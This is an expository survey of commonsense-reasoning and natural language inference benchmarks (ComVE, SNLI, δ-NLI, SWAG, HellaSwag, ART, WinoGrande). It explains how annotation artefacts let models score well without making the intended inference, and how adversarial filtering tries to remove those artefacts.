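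A model can pass one of the two tasks and fail the other on the same pair of sentences. One pair sets "New York is located in the northeastern part of USA" against the same sentence with the two places swapped. The original ELMo got both tasks wrong on this pair. After fine-tuning on text stating that New York is a city and the USA is a country, it chose the right sentence but still not the right reason. Another pair offers two endings to "I'm too full for lunch, so I'm going": "for a walk" and "to eat more". The models failed on this pair with or without fine-tuning. It is the closest of the published examples to an ordinary defeasible inference, because the reader has to work out what someone who is full will probably do next.

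### The larger version

The following year the same group ran a public competition at SemEval, an annual series of shared tests for language-processing systems. *SemEval-2020 Task 4* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes the new benchmark, ComVE (Commonsense Validation and Explanation). It has 11,997 items: 10,000 for training, 997 for development and 1,000 for the final test. Hundreds of paid online workers wrote them, and the organisers accepted only about 30% of submissions.

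Wang and colleagues used what they call an operational definition of making sense. They asked people to write statements that "obey or violate their commonsense knowledge about the world", and the label records which kind the writer meant to produce. They note that "making sense" can also mean that a sentence is meaningful, whether or not it is plausible, but they do not use it that way.

The definition covers a wide range of statements, and only some of the items involve a defeasible inference. One published example is about whether a mother is happy or upset when her son gets high grades, and a suitable update could change the answer. Another is that China's territory is larger than Japan's, a geographical fact that no added detail about a scene would overturn.

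Sentences can also fail to make sense in different ways. Lepori, Hu and colleagues illustrate this in *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) with ways of chilling a drink. Using ice is probable, using snow is improbable, using fire is impossible, and using yesterday is inconceivable. In experiments in *Shades of Zero* (2025), people could tell these four categories apart, though they gave impossible and inconceivable events about the same likelihood, near zero. Ranking two sentences doesn't show whether a model makes these distinctions, which is a good argument for also asking it why a sentence doesn't make sense.

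ComVE, which 39 teams entered, has two subtasks that test whether a model can explain why a statement doesn't make sense. In one, the model picks from three reasons. In the other, it writes its own, and crowdworkers rated 100 of each system's reasons on a scale from 0 to 3. A reason that merely negated the statement usually earned 1, and a solid explanation earned 3.

| Subtask | Teams | Best system | Humans |
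|---|---|---|---|
| Find the statement that does not make sense | 39 | 97.0% | 99.1% |
| Choose the reason | 27 | 95.0% | 97.8% |
| Write the reason (average rating, 0 to 3) | 17 | 2.10 | 2.58 |

The human percentages come from trial data, not the items the systems competed on, so a gap of two or three points may not mean much. The gap is larger for writing reasons. BLEU scores were as unhelpful for judging these reasons as they were for δ-NLI. The system whose reasons people rated highest came eighth on BLEU, and one team found that a system copying the faulty statement as its explanation would have come fourth.

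### Why the scores rose so quickly

The best accuracy on choosing the sentence rose from 74% to 97% in a year. The datasets differ, but the baselines suggest that ComVE was about as hard as the earlier one. *ECNU-SenseMaker at SemEval-2020 Task 4* (Zhao, Tao and colleagues, 2020) lists a BERT baseline of 71.2% on ComVE, close to BERT's 70.1% on the earlier items. Fine-tuning raised BERT's accuracy to 89.1%, and the larger RoBERTa model reached 94.5%. Much of the improvement therefore came from training on sentences by the same writers, which the 2019 models had not done, and some of it may have come from learning those writers' habits.

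Wang and colleagues found several such habits. Dozens of items used the pattern "put XXX into YYY", and many workers had thought of the same comparisons of size or speed. The organisers had shown workers who were short of ideas sentences from Open Mind Common Sense, a collection of everyday facts. The three best systems also used that collection, and the organisers suspected that some answers had leaked to the systems through it and through ConceptNet, a related database. Zhao and colleagues, whose system came first at choosing reasons, trained it on sentences generated from ConceptNet and said that these resembled the text of ComVE.

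The clearest flaw was in the reasons. In the training set, negative words such as "not" were about three times as common in correct reasons as in wrong ones, probably because people naturally explain a mistake by saying what things are not or cannot do. If exactly one of three reasons contains "not", a model using only this pattern would pick that reason and be right about 60% of the time, because that reason is three times as likely to be correct as each of the others. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The pattern would fail for the elephant example, where "An elephant cannot eat a fridge" is a wrong reason and the correct one has no negative word.

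The organisers had checked the development and test items more strictly, and the negative words were only about 40% more common in correct reasons in those sets. The same trick would be right about 41% of the time there, so it cannot account for a score of 95%. Correct reasons in these two sets were also about 10% longer than wrong ones, which is another small clue. Wang and colleagues thought that the negative words made the subtask easier, but they did not report how well a model would do with the reasons alone.

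They also called the first subtask "relatively easy" by definition, since a model only has to find the less plausible of two statements, and proposed having models judge single statements instead. *Vera* (2023) describes a model that does this, giving each statement a plausibility score from 0 to 1. Its developers tried it on 27 common-sense mistakes that ChatGPT had made and their corrected versions. The model caught 74% of the mistakes, and 91% of the statements it rejected were wrong. However, the developers left defeasible statements to future work, so the toy elephant is still a problem for this approach.

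### Other ways to find the right sentence

Even without these flaws, a model could prefer the turkey because the whole sentence is more probable as text, because "turkey" belongs to the same topic as "fridge", or because turkeys are among the things people typically keep in fridges. In this pair, each of these leads to the same answer as a judgement about size, so a correct choice cannot show whether the model relied on size or on one of the others.

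A model's probabilities alone can often identify the more sensible of two sentences. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) compared the probabilities that three families of models with 7 billion parameters gave to paired sentences. The models gave the sensible sentence the higher probability in 91% to 97% of pairs when the alternative was a sentence like "The laptop bought the teacher" or "The actor won the battle". When both participants were people and only their roles changed, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", the figure fell to between 71% and 82%.

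Kauf and colleagues warn that a sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are. People tend to write about unusual events and leave out what everyone knows, so how often an event appears in text is a poor guide to how often it happens.

To separate the possible explanations, researchers need pairs in which they point to different answers. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, used sets of sentences that differ only in the last word, such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the…":

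| Last word | Possible? | Typical? | Related to the topic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| patient | yes | no | yes |
| guest | yes | no | no |
| medication | no | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no | no |

The models did well on pairs like "doctor" and "stamp", where the choice is like that between the turkey and the elephant. The critical comparison was between "guest" and "medication". A guest is unlikely to discover a cure, but a medication cannot discover one at all. Every model, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. In a separate family of ten models, with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, no model rose above chance at any stage of training.

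This is good evidence that topical fit can outweigh possibility in a model's predictions, and that a model that succeeds on easier pairs may still be relying on topical fit. The evidence covers only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does something only a living thing can do, and only 154 pairs in English and fewer in Mandarin. Michaelov and colleagues also tested only base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

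A model may also have information that doesn't show up in its sentence probabilities. Lepori and colleagues looked for it in the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a sentence. They paired sentences from two categories, such as probable and impossible, subtracted one sentence's internal numbers from the other's, and averaged the differences over many pairs. This average defines a direction in the model's internal space, and they classified new pairs by checking which sentence lay further along it.

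In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method matched or beat sentence probability for every pair of categories the researchers could test. This was also true of the deliberately misleading pairs, some of which came from the same collection as the sentence about the cure. So a model can give "medication" the higher probability even though its internal state distinguishes the possible sentence from the impossible one. But the researchers needed labelled examples to find each direction, and they offer only preliminary evidence that models use these directions when they generate text.

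### What newer models do

Larger models have since outscored the winners of the competition. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) tested three sizes of Llama 2 on ComVE, with 20 solved examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. The smallest, with 7 billion parameters, scored 52% to 55%, depending on whether it gave its explanation before or after its answer. The middle one scored about 76%, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, scored 98.5%, or about 15 errors on 999 items. The items had been public for three years when Llama 2 came out in 2023, so it may have seen some of them in training.

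A follow-up, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), covered 75 models and found that accuracy generally rose with size within each family. The researchers also inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the sentences. Only 1.4% of the insertions changed the answer of Qwen2.5-72B, one of the largest models in the study.

Siegel and colleagues point out that an inserted word can change whether a sentence makes sense, as adding "toy" before "elephant" would, and a model that understood the sentence should then change its answer. They were studying whether models' explanations mention the words that influenced their answers, so they did not collect new correct answers for the altered pairs.

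Recent tests suggest that a problem is much harder to notice when nobody has said there is one. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests for help with plans that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded each with distracting numbers. The title refers to a question about whether to drive or walk to a car wash 50 metres away. Some models recommend walking because the distance is short, though the car has to be there to be washed. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models tested, but it identified the problem and declined to go along with the plan in only 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%.

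These rates do not apply to everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept revising the requests until a strong model failed on them. Recent models also had trouble with *BrainBench* (2026), a set of common-sense trick questions. On questions that depended on an unstated physical constraint, the models tested averaged 40%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 73%.

Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. They took cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but helped with the plan anyway, and asked those models about the underlying fact on its own. All four answered correctly more than 90% of the time. This supports their argument for those cases, but a model that has already mentioned a problem can be expected to recognise it again. Wu and colleagues did not run this test on cases in which a model had never mentioned the problem,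 where the knowledge is more likely to be missing.

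## How can a model find the right answer without making the inference?

In ComVE, negative words such as "not" were more common in correct reasons than in wrong ones, so a model could have used them as a clue. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, suggest that such annotation artefacts arise because paid writers develop habits for producing sentences quickly. Someone writing many weakeners might repeatedly mention things people lack, or move the scene to an unusual place. For example, the δ-NLI weakener for the rule about funeral expenses is "You are not financially stable to help out".

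That sentence is a valid weakener. Artefacts are a fault of the whole collection, in which certain wording appears with one label much more often than with the others. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, artefacts don't make any single item incorrect.

Suppose that a test has 1,000 updates, half of them weakeners, and that the word "not" occurs in 120 of the weakeners and 30 of the strengtheners. (These numbers are invented.) A program answers "weakener" whenever it finds "not" and "strengthener" otherwise. It gets 120 weakeners and 470 strengtheners right, which is 590 out of 1,000, or 59%, without using the premise or the hypothesis. When the two labels are equally common, the general formula is:

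accuracy = 50% + ½ × (share of weakeners with the cue − share of strengtheners with the cue)

Here the shares are 24% and 6%, so the cue adds nine points. Only 15% of the updates contain "not", which limits how much this one word can help, but a program can combine cues. If "alone" occurs in another 100 weakeners and 20 strengtheners, a program that looks for both words scores 67%. A neural network trained on tens of thousands of updates can pick up many more cues, including sentence length and combinations of words.

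To measure how well the wording predicts the label, researchers hide part of every item and train a model, called a partial-input baseline, on the rest. If the hidden part is needed to determine the label, the model should do no better than always choosing the most common label. A higher score means that the visible part contains information about the label, but that information may reflect a writer's habits or real knowledge of the world.

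### Story endings without the story

In the Story Cloze test, published in 2016, a model reads the first four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. To try to prevent shortcuts, the test's makers had the same worker write both endings to a story, so that a model could not use differences between authors to find the answer. They also required each ending to be realistic when read on its own. They tried nine simple methods on the test, and all scored close to chance.

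In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) trained a simple classifier on story endings without the stories. Its inputs were each ending's length, short sequences of letters, and short sequences of words, with most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs replaced by their parts of speech. Given one ending at a time, it correctly labeled the ending as right or wrong 64.5% of the time. Given both endings to a story, it chose the right one 72.4% of the time, only 2.3 points below the best system at the time. A language model they trained to use the story too chose correctly only 67.7% of the time.

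One of the stories is about John, who acts silly to impress a girl at work. The right ending is "The girl found this charming, and gave him a second chance", and the wrong one is "John was happy about being rejected". The pair shows two of the patterns the classifier had learned. Wrong endings were more likely to begin with a name, and right endings more likely to contain "and". Wrong endings also contained more negative words, such as "hates".

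Better instructions to writers may help. The instructions for COPA, an older test in which a model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event, told writers to be brief and to avoid names and slang. The classifier of Schwartz and colleagues scored only 53.2% on COPA, where chance is 50%, though they concede that the test's smaller size may be part of the reason.

### Hypotheses without the premise

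The following year, three groups tried the same thing on SNLI, whose writers had known the label before writing each hypothesis. Besides Gururangan and colleagues, these were Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, and Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*. All three trained a program to label the hypothesis without the premise:

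| Who | Program | Accuracy on SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| (majority baseline) | always gives the most common label | 34.3% |
| Tsuchiya | Naive Bayes, which uses single words | 63.3% |
| Gururangan and colleagues | fastText, which uses words and pairs of words | 67.0% |
| Poliak and colleagues | InferSent, a neural network | 69.0% |

These scores include lucky guesses, so they don't mean that two-thirds of the hypotheses give away their labels. A program that could read the label off half of the hypotheses and guessed the rest would score about 67% (50% plus a third of the other 50%). Half is still a large share for a task that is supposed to be about the relation between two sentences.

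Gururangan and colleagues looked for the words most strongly associated with each label and suggested how they got there:

| Label | Telltale words | Likely habit |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, at least | replacing a detail with something more general |
| neutral | tall, sad, first, because | adding a plausible detail, cause or purpose |
| contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | denying the scene or describing an incompatible one |

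Poliak and colleagues measured how much a word gives away by the share of its occurrences that carry a given label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

In their counts, "sleeping" appeared in 108 hypotheses, 88% of them contradictions, and "Nobody" appeared in 52, all of them contradictions. The premises are captions of photographs, which mostly show people doing something, so a writer can contradict almost any caption by saying the person is asleep. Cats probably appear in contradictions because so many of the photographs show dogs.

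SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their example of an entailed caption was "There are animals outdoors", which contains two of the telltale words, and their neutral example added a purpose, "to catch a stick". The length of a hypothesis was also a clue, since half of those with at least twelve words were neutral and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

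Tsuchiya repeated his experiment on SICK, another dataset based partly on photo captions. This time his program scored 56.7%, the same as the majority baseline. Tsuchiya thinks the difference may be due to how SICK's makers produced its sentences. They applied rules to existing sentences and didn't ask anyone to write a sentence for a given label.

However, a dataset can pass this test and still contain shortcuts. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) show that a program can detect some trivial patterns only if it has the whole item. SNLI also has such a pattern. Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise in 8.8% of its entailed pairs, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs. A program could exploit this by matching words, but testing a model without the premise would not reveal it. Gururangan and colleagues report that earlier research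 found that word overlap predicts the label in SICK too.

A model can also score well without the premise by learning facts about the world or patterns in how the researchers made the data. Poliak and colleagues tested a model without premises on ten datasets, and it beat the majority baseline on six. In one of these, the hypotheses attribute properties to people and things, as in "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient". Anyone can tell which of these is true without a premise, because experts are people and campaigns are not, and the model had learned something about the world from such examples. In another, a computer generated the hypotheses by swapping words for supposed paraphrases, and bad swaps produced sentences such as "That is the road the system works". The model seems to have learned that ungrammatical sentences were usually labelled "not entailed".

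Replacing the human writers with language models makes the problem worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and had each write hypotheses for a third of the training captions. A BERT classifier that received only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the three new datasets, compared with 72% on the human-written one. GPT-4 often wrote that the people were swimming in a pool, which contradicts nearly any caption of a scene on dry land. The word "swimming" appears in roughly a third of its contradictions.

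These results don't show how a model behaves when it receives the premise. Gururangan and colleagues tested three models that did. The best scored 93.4% on the items that their hypothesis-only program had labelled correctly and 72.7% on the rest. The gap suggests that the model relied on the cues, but a model that used nothing else would have scored far below 72.7% on the remaining items. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue that a model trained on data with such cues may still learn to use the whole item.

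### Arguments with the claim reversed

One dataset allowed researchers to cancel out most of the cues and see what was left. In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a model reads a claim and a reason for it, and must choose the assumption that connects them, known as the warrant. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, give an example along these lines:

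- Claim: Google is not a harmful monopoly.
- Reason: Nobody is forced to use Google.
- Correct warrant: Other search engines do not send their users to Google.
- Alternative: Every other search engine sends its users to Google.

The alternative reverses the argument, because if every other search engine leads back to Google, people's freedom to choose another one is no defence. A reader needs to know something about search engines, consumer choice and monopolies to see this.

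The best of 20 training runs of BERT scored 77%, close to the 79.8% average for people without training. Niven and Kao found this suspicious because the training set has only 1,210 examples, which don't supply the necessary knowledge. They then trained BERT on the two warrants without the claim or the reason, and its best run still scored 71%.

The strongest single cue was again the word "not". It appears in only one of the two warrants in 64% of the items, and that warrant is correct 61% of the time. A program that chose the warrant containing "not" in those items and guessed at random on the rest would score about 57% across the whole dataset, but only about 52% on the test portion, where the cue was much weaker. BERT must therefore have used other patterns too. Niven and Kao found weaker cues in common words such as "is", "do" and "are".

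Because the alternative warrant supports the opposite claim, they could make a mirror image of every item. In the Google example, they changed the claim to "Google is a harmful monopoly", kept the reason and both warrants, and switched the correct answer. Each warrant is now right in one copy and wrong in the other, so its wording alone no longer indicates the answer. A program that ignores the claim chooses the same warrant both times and scores exactly 50%. BERT, trained on the original items and given the full text of the new ones, averaged 50%, and its best run reached 53%.

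Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". Their evidence supports this for the BERT models they trained, which failed to change their answers when the claim changed to its opposite. It doesn't show that a larger model, or one with more training examples, would fail in the same way. They also argue that cues account for all of the original 77%, but they reach that total by adding differences between the best runs of separate experiments. This method is rough, and its result is much weaker evidence than the mirrored items.

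### What can a model tell from the update?

Rudinger and colleagues knew about these findings when they published δ-NLI, and they trained versions of RoBERTa on incomplete items. One version received only the hypothesis and the update, and another received only the update:

| Part | Majority baseline | Update only | Hypothesis and update | Premise, hypothesis and update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ-SNLI | 50.3% | 65.1% | 79.7% | 81.6% |
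| δ-ATOMIC | 50.5% | 65.2% | 77.7% | 78.3% |
| δ-SOCIAL | 51.6% | 71.6% | 86.2% | (no premise) |

A model given only the update beat the majority baseline by about 15 points on δ-SNLI and δ-ATOMIC and by 20 on δ-SOCIAL, roughly half of RoBERTa's lead when it received the full input. If we allow for lucky guesses as before, a program would need to identify the correct label for about 30% of the updates in δ-SNLI and δ-ATOMIC, and about 43% in δ-SOCIAL, to reach these scores. The leak is smaller than SNLI's but still serious.

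Rudinger and colleagues take the update-only scores as a sign of annotation artefacts, though they don't list the words responsible. Some of the success may instead come from knowledge of social norms, especially in δ-SOCIAL. Someone who reads only "You are not financially stable to help out" can guess that the missing rule was that people should contribute money, and that this sentence is an excuse for not doing so. A model that had learned what social norms usually require could make the same guess. Rudinger and colleagues did not ask people to label the updates alone, which would be one way to find out how often such guesses are possible.

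RoBERTa also did almost as well without the premise. Its accuracy fell by only 1.9 points on δ-SNLI and 0.6 on δ-ATOMIC. This seems to be a problem for a test of whether new information changes a conclusion drawn from a premise, because RoBERTa may not have been reasoning about the original situation at all.

### When the premise is redundant

Rudinger and colleagues offer a more innocent explanation, using the old example of Tweety. The premise is that Tweety is a bird, the hypothesis is that Tweety flies, and the update is that Tweety is a penguin. A reasoner needs the premise to arrive at the hypothesis. But once the hypothesis is given, the update is enough to reject it, because penguins don't fly. The update even implies the premise, since every penguin is a bird. A model can therefore validly label this update a weakener without seeing the premise.

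The same is often true when the update doesn't imply the premise. Pitchforks make it more likely that two men are farmers whether or not they are standing among green hills. By Bayes' rule, the label depends on whether the update is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The premise affects the label only if it changes the result of that comparison. Suppose the hypothesis is that a woman is on her way to work and the update is that she is wearing a swimsuit. On its own, the update weakens the hypothesis. If the premise is that she is walking towards a lifeguard's chair, the same update strengthens the hypothesis. A test would need only a few such items to depend on the premise, but the writers weren't asked to produce them.

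The scores in the table help to distinguish this explanation from artefacts in the updates. Hiding the hypothesis as well as the premise lowered RoBERTa's score by another 12 to 15 points in every part of the dataset. That should not have happened if the model had relied only on the style of the update, so it was using the relation between the hypothesis and the update, as a person would in the Tweety example. This does not prove that it made an inference, because that relation may contain shortcuts too, such as words that tend to occur together in strengthening pairs.

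Rudinger and colleagues also removed the premise from the generation task. Workers who saw the full item judged how often GPT2-XL's sentences had the requested effect:

| Part | With the premise | Without the premise |
|---|---|---|
| δ-SNLI | 64.4% | 53.5% |
| δ-ATOMIC | 61.9% | 60.3% |

On δ-SNLI, giving models the premise raised the score by 11 points, far more than in classification. This makes sense, because a model that writes an update without knowing the scene can easily contradict it, whereas the updates in classification have already been written to fit. Rudinger and colleagues suggest that the premise mattered less in δ-ATOMIC because its situations are less specific. They add that all the models wrote worse updates than people did, so a better model might use the premise more in both parts.

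Finally, they had people judge the δ-SNLI updates that GPT2-XL had written without being given the premise. The raters judged each update once with only the hypothesis and once with the premise as well. They found 47.8% of the updates correct both times and 34.1% incorrect both times, so the premise did not change their verdict on about four updates in five. Another 12.4% seemed correct until the raters saw the premise, and the remaining 5.7% must have seemed incorrect until they saw it.

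This is the most direct evidence that the premise is often redundant. However, a model that had never seen the premise wrote these updates, so they may depend on it less than updates by people who had read it. The 12.4% also shows that the premise is sometimes essential, and a classifier without it would have no good way to recognise those cases.

### Cues and newer models

Recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers another way to tell a shortcut from an inference. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options of multiple-choice questions, without the questions themselves. All 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 chose the right answer 55.7% of the time on ARC, a set of school science questions.

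Some of the written reasoning revealed shortcuts. In one example, the question was which object could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. It chose the engine because that was the only object not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the shortcut stopped working.

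More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false options or tried to reconstruct the question. When a model tried to reconstruct an ARC question, its reconstruction matched the real question's meaning 83% of the time if it answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered incorrectly. Reconstructing a question from its answer options is similar to guessing a norm from the excuse for breaking it. Balepur and colleagues could not rule out that the models had been trained on some of the questions, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

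In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested whether eight recent models still benefit from artefacts in natural language inference. They made new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, so that none of the models could have seen them. In one group, the hypotheses followed the style of MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with similar artefacts. In the other, the instructions ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

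The researchers then deleted every noun, which removes most of what a reader needs but leaves words like "not" in place. The models kept 50% to 75% of their lead over chance on the MultiNLI-style items and 37% to 57% on the items without cues. When the researchers instead deleted everything except nouns and verbs, which removes "not" and "never", the models did better on the items without cues. Recent models evidently can exploit the old artefacts when they have little other information.

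With the text intact, however, the same models correctly labelled 93% to 98% of the items without cues, so they could draw these inferences without the best-known artefacts. The items were fairly easy, though, and only one volunteer had checked most of them. On an ordinary MultiNLI item, the cue and the inference lead to the same label, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used.

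## Can artefacts be removed by filtering or rewriting the items?

Instructions to writers can rule out only cues that somebody has already noticed. From 2018 onwards, researchers tried repairs that might also remove unnoticed cues. In adversarial filtering, they use a model to find items or answer options it gets right too easily, then remove or replace them. In balancing, they give each item a twin in which the other answer is correct, so a cue in the options helps with one twin and misleads on the other.

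### Replacing the easy wrong answers

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) used adversarial filtering to build 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. Each question has a caption, the start of the next caption and four ways to finish it. In one, a woman on a stage takes a seat at the piano, and the right ending is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". One wrong ending puts her in the crowd, watching the dancers. The inference is defeasible, since she might have sat down to make a speech.

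The right endings came from the real captions. Because people who write wrong answers tend to leave artefacts, Zellers and colleagues had a small language model generate the wrong ones, 1,023 for each caption. They started with nine of these per caption and improved the selection by repeating four steps:

1. Split the captions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train a classifier on the 80% to tell real endings from generated ones.
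3. In the other 20%, find the generated endings that the classifier rates below the real one. These are the easy ones.
4. Replace two easy endings per caption with others from the pool that the classifier rates more highly.

The classifier combined four simple models of style, which used features such as an ending's length, how predictable its words were, and the order of its common words and parts of speech. Its accuracy began at about 60% and fell almost to chance. Crowdworkers then compared each real ending with five of the remaining generated ones. The researchers kept the item if the worker ranked the real ending first or second, which happened 73.7% of the time. People scored 88% on the finished questions, and no tested model reached 60%.

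### Why SWAG lasted only months

BERT came out later the same year and scored 86.7%. To find out how, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, trained and tested it on incomplete versions of the questions:

| What BERT received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Caption and endings | 86.7% |
| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with their words in random order | 60.4% |
| (chance) | 25.0% |

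Most of BERT's success therefore didn't depend on the event in the caption. The generated endings contained cues that BERT could use to identify them, and many of those cues remained when the words were in random order.

Zellers and colleagues then reran the filter with BERT as the classifier. With SWAG's generated endings, BERT's accuracy levelled off at about 75%, however many endings the filter replaced. With endings from GPT, a stronger language model that OpenAI released in 2018, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%. A filter can only choose from the endings it is given, and BERT could recognise too many of SWAG's endings as machine-written, though the four simple models could not.

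HellaSwag used GPT to generate the wrong endings and BERT-Large to filter them. It kept some of the video captions and added passages from how-to articles on WikiHow. In the WikiHow items, a model reads up to three sentences and chooses the next two. BERT could still find the real ending half the time when endings were three sentences long, because the extra length gave GPT more chances to make mistakes. With two-sentence endings, BERT's accuracy fell to about 40%, while people still scored 93.5%.

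The endings for the video captions were much shorter, and at first people picked the real one only 60% of the time. Over several rounds, the researchers replaced wrong endings that workers found realistic, until people picked the real one 94% of the time. BERT's score also rose during these rounds, so the human check undid part of the filtering.

| | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Best ELMo-based model | 59% | 33.3% |
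| BERT-Large | 86.7% | 47.3% |
| Humans | 88% | 95.6% |

A BERT model trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, though the task in both is to choose what happens next. Zellers and colleagues concluded that models like BERT were "rapid surface learners" that learned patterns specific to one dataset. Their conclusion explains the SWAG result well, but the low HellaSwag score is weaker evidence about common sense in general, because the filter had selected wrong endings that BERT tended to mistake for the right one.

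### A test tuned to one model

If a model helps to choose the questions, the benchmark may measure that model's particular weaknesses. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) raises this objection. The objection can be tested on ART, an earlier benchmark, because its makers filtered it twice with different models.

Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*, built ART to test abduction, which is inference to the most plausible explanation. In their example, Carl goes to a store desperate for flour tortillas and leaves very frustrated. A model has to choose whether the cashier was rude or the store had only corn tortillas. A rude cashier would explain most shoppers' frustration, but the corn tortillas are a better explanation here because Carl wanted flour ones.

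The two observations in each ART item are the first and last sentences of a short story. Workers wrote what might have happened in between, and other workers changed a few words of these explanations to make them implausible. The training stories have about four plausible and nine implausible explanations each, or about 36 possible pairs per story. Bhagavatula and colleagues trained BERT on part of the data and tested it on the rest. When BERT chose the plausible explanation, they usually swapped in a pair from the same story that was harder for BERT to tell apart. They did this 50 times, with fewer swaps in the later rounds. Since people wrote all the explanations, a model could not succeed by recognising machine-written text, as BERT had on SWAG.

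They also made a version with GPT as the filter:

| Model tested | Before filtering | Filtered with GPT | Filtered with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 80% | 52.6% | 63.1% |
| BERT | 88% | 72.0% | 68.6% |

Each model scored lowest on the version of the data that it had filtered. BERT led GPT by 8 points before filtering, by 19 after GPT filtered the data, and by 6 after BERT filtered it. A filtered benchmark is therefore a poor way to compare the model that filtered it with other models.

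However, each filter also lowered the other model's score by 16 or 17 points, so the two models shared many weaknesses. Similarly, BERT-Large scored highest on HellaSwag even though it had been the filter. Bhagavatula and colleagues thought this overlap was a reasonable sign, but no guarantee, that ART would stay difficult for later models.

"Abductive Commonsense Reasoning", which introduced ART, reported that the dataset was free of simple artefacts because basic classifiers scored close to the 50% expected by chance. But BERT scored 59.5% when given only the two explanations, without the story. The filter had removed the cues that basic classifiers could use, but not all of those that BERT could use.

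### Removing predictable items

The filtering used for SWAG, HellaSwag and ART required a supply of alternative answers. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite, which needs only the finished items and discards the predictable ones.

WinoGrande is a large successor to the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 problems that experts wrote to resist statistical shortcuts. In one, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the reader must decide what "it" refers to. If "large" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Language models were reaching about 90% on a variant of the challenge by 2019. Sakaguchi and colleagues had crowdworkers write 77,000 problems in such pairs, with a blank in place of the pronoun, and kept the 53,000 that other workers could answer reliably. AFLite then worked as follows:

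1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the problems, set those aside, and use it to turn each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers.
2. Choose 10,000 problems at random and train a simple linear classifier to predict the answers from the numbers. Record its predictions for the problems outside the 10,000, and repeat the whole step 64 times.
3. Give each problem a predictability score.
4. Remove the 500 problems with the highest scores, as long as their scores are at least 0.75.
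5. Start again from step 2, and stop when a round removes fewer than 500.

The score of problem i is:

score(i) = correct predictions for i / all predictions for i

In the first round, each problem gets about 50 predictions. A problem that the classifiers get right 45 times scores 0.90 and is a candidate for removal, but one they get right 27 times scores 0.54 and stays. Only classifiers that did not train on a problem contribute to its score, so a high score means that a pattern in the other problems predicts its answer. By the end, only 12,282 problems were left. Each would get about 12 predictions, so chance affects the scores more in the last rounds.

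*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) gives the theory behind AFLite. Ideally, one would find the subset of items on which the classifiers do worst, but there are far too many subsets to check. AFLite instead scores each item by how often classifiers that weren't trained on it label it correctly, then removes the items with the highest scores. The average score estimates the classifiers' accuracy on new items, so removing these items should lower that accuracy. The classifiers can then find other patterns in the remaining items, so AFLite retrains them each round. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on SNLI after a single pass of filtering with one model, and 62.6% after the full procedure.

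People scored 94% on WinoGrande, and the best model, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, scored 79.1%. AFLite had removed problems that could be solved by matching positive words with positive words and negative words with negative words. In one, a monkey loves to play with the balls and ignores the blocks because he finds the ____ exciting. "Exciting" matches "loves", which points to the balls, and if "dull" replaces it, "dull" matches "ignores", which points to the blocks. This matching doesn't help with a problem that AFLite kept, in which Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so ____ had less time to get ready for school.

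### What the filter throws away

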